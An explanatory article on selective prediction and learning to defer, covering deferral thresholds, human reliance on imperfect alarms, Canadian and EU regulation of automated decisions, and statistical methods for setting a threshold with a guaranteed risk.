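# Learning to defer and selective prediction: sending only uncertain cases to people

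## What selective prediction and learning to defer do

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only when its confidence passes a set threshold and otherwise abstains. In learning to defer, developers train the rule that hands cases to a person, and the training accounts for that person's likely errors as well as the model's. Both methods suit work where cases arrive faster than experts can examine them and many are easy, such as screening scans, checking for fraud or reviewing posts that users have reported. In their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) expect fewer errors on the cases the model keeps, more trust from users and less expert time spent, because people step in on only a small number of cases.

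The idea of letting a model refuse some cases dates from work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the lowest error rate such a machine could reach if it could refuse a given share of characters. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule for refusing. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, formalized the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took into account the person who receives the refused cases and introduced the name "learning to defer".

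### One case, from arrival to decision

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 cases a week, and 100 of them are positive, meaning they contain what it is looking for, such as a tumour or a fraudulent claim. The model gives each case a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the case is positive. The organisation sets the threshold at, say, 0.5%.

If a case scores 0.2%, below the threshold, the model records it as negative and no person reviews it. This is a closed case. If a case scores 2%, above the threshold, it goes into a queue, where a reviewer examines it and makes the final decision. This is a deferred case. The scores can be read as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, so that about two in a hundred of the cases that score 2% should turn out positive.

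Some systems have two thresholds. Madras and colleagues describe a version in which the model settles low scores as negative and high scores as positive, and passes on whatever falls between. The invented organisation here lets its model close cases only as negative, and every suspected positive goes to a person. At the end of the week its figures are these:

| | Cases | Truly positive | Share positive |
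|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by the model as negative | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Deferred to reviewers | 3,000 | 93 | 3.1% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Coverage, the share of all cases that the model closes, is 70%. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it closes, which El-Yaniv and Wiener define as the average loss on accepted cases. The model makes errors on closed cases in 7 of every 10,000 cases overall, or 0.07%, and dividing that by the coverage of 0.7 gives a selective risk of 0.1%. Because this model closes cases only as negative, its selective risk equals its closed-case miss rate, the share of closed negatives that are actually positive. If it also closed cases as positive, its selective risk would include false positives as well as misses, and could differ from the miss rate.

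The miss rate of one in a thousand needs to be compared with the prevalence, which is the share of positives in a set of cases, and with the total number of positives. Prevalence in the whole stream is only 1%, so if the organisation had closed 7,000 cases at random, about 70 of them would have been positive. The model does ten times better than chance, which is good but much less impressive than 99.9% accuracy suggests. Seven of the 100 positives are in the closed pile, so the whole system can find at most 93% of them even if the reviewers never make a mistake, and each positive that a reviewer overlooks lowers that ceiling by one percentage point.

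Deferral also changes what reviewers see. In their queue, 3.1% of cases are positive, compared with 1% in the full stream. The cases are also harder on average, because the model has already taken out the ones that were easy for it.

Raising the threshold closes more cases and saves more time, but the model found the added cases less clear, so the miss rate on closed cases will normally rise. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that when the set of possible classifiers is infinite, no learner can in general guarantee both zero error and answers to a fixed share of cases, even if a perfect classifier exists and the labels contain no noise. For simple linear classifiers, they constructed a data distribution on which a learner that guarantees zero error must refuse every case. On other data, such a learner can answer many more cases. Still, an organisation that closes 70% of its cases should assume that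 some are closed wrongly and estimate how many.

We know the answer is seven only because the example is invented. In a running system, we would have to review closed cases to find the number.

Plain selective prediction sends a case to a person whenever the model is unsure, whoever that person is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes learning to defer as usually also modeling, explicitly, the performance of the human expert who takes over. An uncertain case may therefore stay with the model if reviewers do even worse on cases of that kind, and a case on which the model is fairly confident may go to a reviewer who does better than the model. Madras and colleagues prove that this difference disappears if reviewers do equally well on every case.

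### Two designs that share the name

People use "selective prediction" and "human–AI deferral" for two arrangements that differ in a way that matters more than the choice of algorithm.

In design (a), used in the example, the model closes its confident cases without a person seeing them. Madras and colleagues describe this design as a cascade. If the model predicts, its prediction is the system's output, and if it passes, the decision-maker decides alone.

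In design (b), a person decides every case. The model shows its opinion only when it is confident, in the hope that people will stop relying on advice that is little better than a guess. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* comes close to this in a medical setting, with an algorithm that provides guidance on easy cases and appeals to the human expert on difficult ones. "Guidance" suggests that a clinician still decides, but the description could just as easily be read as design (a), and the same mathematics would work for both.

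Design (a) saves more expert time because reviewers open only 3,000 files a week. In design (b) they open all 10,000 and save time only by working faster on the cases that come with advice. However, design (b) gives people a chance to catch the model's errors. Suppose seven of the 7,000 confident negatives are really positive, and the reviewer catches five of them. A study of this team would report two misses, a rate of about 0.03% on those cases. With the same model and threshold in design (a), all seven would be missed, and the miss rate would be 0.1%, more than three times as high. A study in which people saw every case therefore measures the person and the model together, and its result cannot be used as the miss rate of the model working alone.

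A person who distrusts good advice may also make the opposite error and overrule the model's correct negatives. The same team would then have more false positives in design (b) than the model alone.

### Compliance, reliance and the silent alarm

How much of a second chance design (b) gives depends on whether people still look when the model's output indicates that there is nothing to find. Psychologists have studied a similar question for years using alarms, and their vocabulary is useful here.

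Compliance is acting on a system's warning, and reliance is taking no action because the system has given no warning. A driver complies with the oil light by pulling over when it comes on, and relies on it by not checking the oil for a year because the light has stayed off.

The distinction goes back to Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students did a visual detection task, modelled on controlling a production plant, with a warning indicator that was more reliable for some than for others. They only partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, and kept responding to worthless ones throughout. Meyer took the results to suggest that trust in a warning system might have two separate dimensions, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

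If compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting the alarm when it is quiet) are separate kinds of trust, false alarms and misses should damage them separately. False alarms should make people respond slowly or ignore alarms. Misses should make people check for themselves while the alarm is quiet, which should hurt their performance on other tasks. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with an automated aid. Among the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. This matches the prediction, and Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively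 independent.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured attention more directly, by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots during a similar simulated mission. Pilots with a perfect alarm spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the system gauges, those with no alarm spent 13.0%, and those with an alarm prone to misses spent 18.6%. The misses did not reduce compliance. When the alarm sounded during a busy period, pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges after 4.0 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts took 16 seconds.

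Unexpectedly, the false-alarm group spent 11.3% of its viewing time on the gauges, about as much as the pilots without any alarm, although its alarm caught nearly every failure. False alarms, too, seemed to have lowered reliance on the alarm.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms and misses affect people differently. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and reported when it left its safe range. Some had no aid, and some had a perfect alarm. Others had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, or one that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students whose alarm missed failures responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, against 0.41 for the perfect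 alarm. The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds. That group also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group when the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong, so these students were apparently checking the gauge even though their alarm had never missed a failure.

False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, and the researchers offered several possible reasons without choosing between them. One is that people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss later or never, so false alarms do more to damage their general opinion of the system. The researchers also noted that their data do not rule out a single kind of trust underlying both behaviours. For deferral, it is safer to treat compliance and reliance as distinct but partly linked.

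When the miss-prone alarm missed a failure, students found it themselves 95% of the time. This is close to a best case, since the experimenters had warned them that the alarm would miss failures, and half of all trials contained a failure. The student pilots did much worse under load. In busy periods, those with a miss-prone alarm detected 58% of failures, against 92% for those with no alarm. An aid that misses failures can evidently leave people detecting fewer of them than they would with no aid, even when the gauges are in plain view.

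But the gauges were in plain view in every condition of these experiments, so an operator could still check them when the alarm was silent. Design (a) removes that check. The seven positives in the closed pile scored below the threshold, which is equivalent to an alarm not sounding, and no one reviews them. The threshold makes reliance on the model complete for all 7,000 closed cases, whatever the reviewers think of the model.

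People who know that an alarm misses things watch more closely. The pilots with the miss-prone alarm, who had been told which way it would err, spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, against 5.7% in the separate group with the perfect alarm. Reviewers in design (a) who learn of a bad miss may also become more suspicious, but next week's 7,000 cases will close exactly as before unless someone with authority over the threshold changes it or orders a check of closed cases. Training reviewers to be more vigilant does not help either, because they do not see the closed cases.

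Complete reliance also leaves no behaviour to measure. The alarm researchers could infer how far each group trusted its alarm from viewing time, response times, tracking error and rates of agreement with the machine. For its closed cases, design (a) produces only a log of 7,000 entries marked "negative", which would look the same if 70 of those cases were positive.

Compliance, by contrast, still matters in design (a), because reviewers act on the cases that reach them. If they take each deferral as a warning, 2,907 of the 3,000 warnings a week (97%) are false. In the false-alarm condition of Dixon and colleagues, 32 of 72 alarms (44%) were false. A deferral need not mean "this is probably positive", and whether reviewers read it that way depends on what the organisation tells them. Either way, they see nearly all of the model's excess caution and none of its misses, so their impression of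 the model is a poor guide to how well it handles the cases it closes.

Some arrangements fall between the two designs. An organisation can let reviewers browse the closed cases and reopen any that look wrong. Reliance then depends partly on reviewers' behaviour again, and the system can record how many closed files they open and what they find. But if they open 20 of the 7,000, the other 6,980 are still handled as in design (a).

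## Decide which outcomes the model may settle alone

Before setting a threshold, the organisation has to choose which answers the model may give without a person. In one-sided closing, the model settles cases in one direction only, either closing clear negatives, as in the invented organisation, or granting clear approvals, and sends everything else to a reviewer. In two-sided closing, the model may settle cases in either direction, so it can refuse as well as grant. Texas's automated scoring of school essays is two-sided because the engine can award low marks as well as high ones.

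Suppose the invented organisation also lets its model close the 50 most suspicious cases each week as positive, and 45 of them are. Reviewers now open 2,950 files a week instead of 3,000, a saving of less than 2%, but five people a week receive a false finding that nobody checked. When positives are rare, nearly all the saving comes from closing negatives, so closing positives as well adds little. When half of all applicants fail to qualify, as may happen with a grant or a permit, refusals make up half the work and the temptation to automate them is much greater.

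False findings are also more likely to be noticed than missed positives. The five people with a false finding will probably object if it harms them, but nobody will complain about the seven positives among the closed cases. An organisation that judged its model by complaints would count up to five errors among 50 positive findings and none among 7,000 negative ones.

### Who would notice a mistake

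Being able to undo or appeal a mistake helps only if somebody notices it. A person refused a benefit gets a letter, knows her own circumstances and can complain, but a patient wrongly told that a scan is normal usually has no way to know. By the time symptoms appear, the delay may have done permanent harm.

| What the model settles | Who bears a mistake | Who would notice | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
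| A benefit, refused | The applicant | The applicant, at once | Usually, on appeal |
| A visa requirement, approved | The public | An officer who rechecks the file | Yes, before the visa is issued |
| An insurance claim, cleared of fraud | The insurer | Probably nobody without an audit | Sometimes, by recovering the money |
| A scan, reported as normal | The patient | Probably nobody until symptoms appear | Often not |

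A common rule of thumb is to let the model make favourable decisions alone and send unfavourable ones to human reviewers. This protects people from wrongful refusals by the model, but it also concentrates the model's errors in favourable decisions, which recipients are least likely to contest. An organisation that follows the rule therefore needs another way to find mistakes.

### Canada's visitor visas

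Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used models on visitor-visa applications since 2018. It began with China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister. Bellissimo Law Group told Parliament in a brief that rules written by experienced officers first remove complex cases, and the model then sorts the rest into three tiers of complexity.

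The model approves eligibility on routine files, confirming that the applicant meets the visa programme's requirements. Routine files include those of certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years (IRCC, 2022). An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the model's approval. On all other files, officers assess eligibility as well. The model cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

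The model therefore never closes a visitor-visa application on its own, because it settles only one question in the file and an officer still handles every file. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system makes the eligibility check on simple files 87% faster, but this figure doesn't measure errors. The department also sends a percentage of automatically approved files for full human review, which gives it some information about mistakes.

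In other programs, the department does let software make the final decision on some applications. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists electronic travel authorisations and an emergency scheme for Ukrainians, in which software approves eligibility, records admissibility and gives some applications final approval. The software can only approve applications, and officers make any refusals.

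Canada requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for tools that make or recommend decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores a system's likely effect on people. IRCC had been using the first models in its visitor-visa system since 2018, and published its assessment, which rated the system "moderate", in January 2022. The catalogue entry for that assessment, *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), includes a 2018 peer review and acknowledges that the review does not fully cover the directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019.

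IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the department's reasoning for a similar pair of tools that handle work permits. The department scored them at level 2, at which "decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement", and still kept an officer on every file. It called the stakes very high but the effects reversible, because a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. It concluded that the tools cause no negative effects themselves, because they only approve.

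That conclusion is premature, because a wrong approval harms someone other than the applicant, and the applicant will not report it. The department checks whether officers approve the same applications as the tools, which is the right safeguard. Applicants outside the routine group may also be worse off, even though the software never refuses them, because their files take longer and get closer scrutiny. Bellissimo Law Group worries that the visitor-visa models are trained on past officers' decisions, including their bias. If officers used to doubt applicants from one country more than others, a model trained on those decisions may seldom classify such applicants as routine. IRCC does train officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse a file. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that officers approve most of the files passed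 to them by a related tool for visitors already in Canada.

In a less prominent Canadian system, the outcome that staff don't routinely review is also the harmful one. Staff must recalculate an employment insurance claim when new information arrives, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts, for terminated or dormant claims, whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change, apart from random spot checks by staff.

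The department reports that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" are labelled correctly, in which case one closed claim in ten is wrong. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that would not change, in which case the figure doesn't show how many closed claims are wrong. An organisation needs the first number to decide whether to let the model close cases.

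The department describes the worst case as a claimant who is owed more but whose claim the model classes as unchanged. It rates the effects as reversible and probably brief. Officers will recalculate if the claimant asks, but someone who was never told of a possible increase has little reason to ask. The questionnaire rated this system level 1, which carries no notice requirement of its own. It rated the work-permit tools level 2, which requires notice, even though an officer works on every file. One reason for the difference is that departments judge their own stakes. The immigration department answered that they were very high, and the insurance department that they were not.

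### What the law asks when no person sees the case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that this is a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person does not invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

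Article 22 still applies to a closed case when people oversee the system. Someone who audits 200 closed cases a month and can change the threshold has no part in the decision on the other closed cases. The audit can help an organisation show that it keeps errors down, which the Court treats as one of the safeguards, but the organisation still needs an exception under Article 22 to close the case. The conditions are stricter for scans, because decisions under the exceptions may use health data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

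It is less clear when closing a case as negative counts as a decision of this kind. The regulation's examples are unfavourable, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, but its wording covers any legal effect, good or bad, so a visa granted by software seems to fall within it. A scan reported as normal arguably affects the patient significantly, since it ends the search for disease. An insurance claim that passes a fraud check and goes on to ordinary handling is harder to classify.

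The 2023 judgment also matters for deferred cases. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and its business partners made the decisions. The Court found that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it and a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. Otherwise, it reasoned, the arrangement could circumvent Article 22, since the agency would not be making the decision and the bank would not have the details of the calculation. The ruling concerned a score passed between companies, but the same reasoning would be a problem for an organisation whose reviewers sign whatever the model suggests. Putting a person at the end of the process may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

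The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, in effect from 5 February 2026. The safeguards, set out in the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*, require that people be told about such decisions and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers may also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

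Under the UK rules, too, a case the model closes alone is solely automated, however well people monitor the system as a whole. But an organisation may now close many such cases if it provides the safeguards, though the law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is consulting on guidance that would define "decision" broadly. Closing a case would then probably count as a decision, though it must also have a significant effect for the rules to apply. Three of the four safeguards depend on the person affected to act first, so they suit a refused applicant far better than a patient wrongly given the all-clear, who learns at most that a machine read the scan.

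Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. For most systems, this does not mean they must check each case. The exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 therefore looks compatible with letting a model close cases alone if overseers sample them, can reopen them and can switch the model off. However, overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", which they arguably cannot do for outputs they never see.

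These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Complying with Article 14 will not ensure compliance with Article 22, so an organisation that lets a model close cases may need to satisfy both.

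### Medical devices that read alone

Medical regulators approve a device for a stated intended use, and the manufacturer has to supply evidence for that use. In the United States, the rule for software that flags urgent scans specifies that the software does not remove cases from the reading queue. A hospital that left the unflagged scans unread would be using the software outside its approval, even if the model were accurate enough for that use.

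Other devices have approval to read images without a clinician. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If it misses the disease, a patient who returns on time gets another chance at detection, so this arrangement best suits diseases that progress slowly. In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark, which allows sale in the EU. It reports chest X-rays that show no abnormality and leaves the others to radiologists, much as the invented organisation does.

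An organisation should check a model's intended use before its accuracy figures. For example, a manufacturer may have tested a triage device only alongside radiologists who read every scan.

### Arguments for and against closing cases

The best argument for letting the model close cases alone is that having people review everything also fails. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) points out that American, European and international health bodies all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, although clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. The pilots described earlier found fewer failures with an alarm prone to missing them than with no alarm, which gives some reason to share this concern. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

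Suppose reviewers at the invented organisation hurry through all 10,000 files and catch 85 of the 100 positives. If the model closes 7,000 files, only 93 positives reach the reviewers, who must catch 85 of them, or about 91%, to match the old total. If the extra time per file raises their detection rate above 91%, they find more positives than they did by reading everything. If the rate stays at 85%, they find only 79. Few organisations know which will happen, and the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening did not test closing cases without human review, because a radiologist still read every low-risk scan.

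The same evidence also supports an argument against letting the model close cases alone. If reviewers are too busy to catch a model's errors, that is a reason to change their work, but the errors remain when nobody looks. Toro-Tobon objects that the clinician-in-the-loop approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Closing cases without a doctor doesn't return that responsibility to developers, so somebody has to accept it explicitly.

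A model's misses can also be more alike than people's. Twenty tired reviewers overlook different things on different days, but a model that cannot recognise one rare kind of tumour will keep missing it in every hospital that uses the same version. The seven misses may then repeatedly affect the same kind of patient, and an average miss rate of 0.1% would hide this.

If the invented organisation handles insurance claims, it can reasonably begin by letting the model close clear negatives, because it bears the loss from any missed fraud itself and can spot-check paid claims. If it reads scans, the patient bears the loss and may never find out why, so the organisation should have evidence from trials in which scans were closed unread, a device approved for that use and a funded audit before it leaves any scan unread. In either case, it should leave positive findings to reviewers, since letting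 the model settle them would spare reviewers 50 files a week but wrongly accuse or alarm five people.

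## Choose a confidence score and set the threshold

After deciding which outcomes its model may settle, an organisation still has to choose a score to rank the cases and a threshold below which the model closes them. The example so far has used a threshold of 0.5% without justification. One way to justify a threshold is to compare the cost of closing a case with the cost of reviewing it.

### Chow's rule

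Chow's 1970 rule uses a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, c for a deferral and 0 for a correct answer. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of p, that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from answering is also 1 − p. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently when p is at least 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a deferral cost of c = 0.2. The model answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-class model never has a reason to defer, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5. The cost of deferral can also vary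 by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A varying cost would suit an organisation where some files take five minutes to review and others take an hour.

This version of the rule treats all errors alike, but missing a tumour is much worse than reviewing a healthy scan. Suppose a missed positive costs as much as 1,000 reviews, and reviewers miss 10% of the positives they see. For a case with probability p of being positive:

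- Closing it has an expected cost of 1,000p.
- Deferring it costs 1 for the review, plus 10% of 1,000p for the positives that reviewers miss, which makes 1 + 100p.

Closing is cheaper when 1,000p is less than 1 + 100p, which means p is below 1/900, or about 0.11%. This cut-off changes with the reviewers' accuracy. It would be 0.10% if they never missed a positive, but 0.20% if they missed half, because each review would catch fewer positives.

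At the organisation's threshold of 0.5%, the same arithmetic implies that missing a positive is only about as bad as doing 222 reviews. An insurer might accept that for small claims, but a hospital probably wouldn't for tumours. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that meaningful costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. That is a fair objection to starting from costs, but every threshold implies a cost ratio, so an organisation that sets its threshold another way should still work out the ratio and ask whether it can defend it.

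### The risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv give formulas for coverage and selective risk. Let g(x) be 1 if the model closes case x and 0 if it defers the case. Let ℓ be 1 if the model's answer f(x) differs from the truth y, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all cases.

Coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

Selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / φ

Each threshold gives one value of φ and one of R. The table shows what might happen at the invented organisation as it raises the threshold. The last column gives the total weekly cost, measured in reviews, using the costs above of 1,000 for each positive the model closes, 1 for each review and 100 for each positive that goes to a reviewer.

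| Close cases scoring below | Coverage | Positives closed | Selective risk | Share positive among the cases just added | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (close nothing) | 0% | 0 | – | – | 20,000 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 17,900 |
| 0.11% | 50% | 3 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 17,700 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 7 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 19,300 |
| 1% | 80% | 14 | 0.18% | 0.70% | 24,600 |
| 3% | 90% | 30 | 0.33% | 1.60% | 38,000 |
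| (close everything) | 100% | 100 | 1.00% | 7.00% | 100,000 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the risk rises slowly from 0.03% at 30% coverage to 0.10% at 70%, then more steeply to 1% at full coverage. That endpoint equals the prevalence because a model that closes every case as negative misses every positive.

The curve shows averages, which can hide a higher risk among the last cases added. At 70% coverage the selective risk is 0.10%, just under the 0.11% cut-off, but 0.20% of the last 2,000 cases added were positive. Closing each of those cases cost as much as 2 reviews on average, while deferring it would have cost as much as 1.2. The organisation should stop at 50% coverage, where the weekly cost is lowest. At 70% it loses most of the benefit of using the model, and at 80% it does worse than if people reviewed everything.

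*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways of choosing a point on the curve without stating costs. An organisation can fix the highest risk it will accept and have the model close as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage and make the risk as low as possible. An organisation that can pay for only 3,000 reviews a week has fixed its coverage at 70%, and has to accept the model's risk at that coverage.

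### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A real organisation has to estimate the curve from labelled cases, and a threshold that it picks because it did well on a sample will usually do somewhat worse afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It works as follows:

1. Fix the model and its score, and collect labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Choose a target risk and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.
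3. Sort the cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle. Count the n cases it accepts and the k errors among them.
4. Find the highest true error rate, b, that is still compatible with so few errors. This is the b at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n cases, from the binomial formula, equals δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
5. If b is below the target, accept more cases. Otherwise accept fewer. Repeat, halving the range each time.
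6. Report the final threshold with its b, and check that b meets the target, since it can end far from it if the score ranks cases badly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold for a 1% error target, allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true error rate would exceed it. On another 5,000 images, the network answered 78.6% of cases and got 0.92% of those wrong.

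Rare positives make such guarantees much weaker. Suppose the invented organisation labels a full week of 10,000 cases and finds 7 positives among the 7,000 that its model would close. If it had fixed the threshold beforehand, it could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.19%. If it had instead chosen the threshold by testing 14 candidates on the same data, the bound would rise to about 0.25%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two options: widening the bound to account for the search, or choosing the threshold on one set and certifying it on another.

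*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that suits a different target, such as the share of all positives that the model closes. The method needs a loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious, and this share qualifies because lowering the threshold never raises it. Given n labelled positives and a target α, the organisation picks the highest threshold at which (positives closed + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. The added 1 in the numerator counts the next positive as closed, which is the worst case. With 99 labelled positives and a target of 10%, the model may close at most nine of them.

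This guarantee holds on average over possible samples, so a threshold set from one particular sample can still miss too much. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%.

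Closing one more case lowers the selective risk if the model is right about it and raises it if the model is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can move both ways, their method may miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds a correction based on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case enters or leaves the sample. With 1,000 labelled photographs and a 90% accuracy target, accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the data and leaves a proof that the estimate is reliable to future work. In the same comparison, a method from *Learn then Test* (2021) that uses the exact binomial calculation was much more cautious because it guarantees meeting the target with high probability, not just on average.

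Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that the problem is real with an exact example where a published threshold rule exceeds its risk target, even though the cases are independent draws from one source. Their alternative starts from a cautious threshold, certified on separate data, and loosens it to accept a limited number of extra cases. The limit depends on the starting coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the starting error rate. For the invented organisation, starting at 50% coverage with 0.06% risk and a target of 0.10%, that product is only 0.02%, and with 10,000 labelled cases their formula allows no extra cases. The method gained coverage on three question-answering benchmarks, though Wang and colleagues report that it is conservative when the margin is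 small. When positives are this rare, it is simpler to choose the threshold on old data and certify it on a fresh sample with the binomial bound.

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases resemble future ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs independent draws from the same population, while conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate exchangeability. A new scanner, a new kind of fraud, or scores that drift after launch would violate it. The guarantee covers only the system as tested, so the organisation needs a new labelled sample if it changes the model or its instructions. Once the system is running, reviewers label only deferred cases, so its ordinary records can't be used to certify a threshold for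 the cases it closes without review.

### Which score to use

A confidence score's ranking and calibration both matter. Ranking is whether the model's correct predictions get higher scores than its wrong ones, and it determines the shape of the risk-coverage curve. Calibration is how well the scores match the true probabilities of being correct. Chow's rule depends on calibration, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

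The simplest score is the top probability, which is the probability the model gives its most likely answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the answers, and the margin is the gap between the top two. These scores can rank cases differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares two images with three possible classes, one with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and the other with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image is more certain by top probability, but the second is more certain by margin (0.32 against 0.21). If there are only two possible answers, as at the invented organisation, all three scores put cases in the same order, so the choice doesn't matter.

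Ensembles, which average the outputs of several copies of a model trained from different random starts, can improve the order. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far each score fell short of a perfect ordering, in which a model answers all the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. On photographs in 100 classes, with networks of three sizes, ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most. A training method that relabels uncertain examples helped slightly. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration but barely changed the shortfall.

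Their explanation is that if a correction keeps cases in the same order, the same cases are closed at any given coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two classes, but only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against histogram binning, which gives every score in a wide range the same value, so the choice among tied cases is effectively random.

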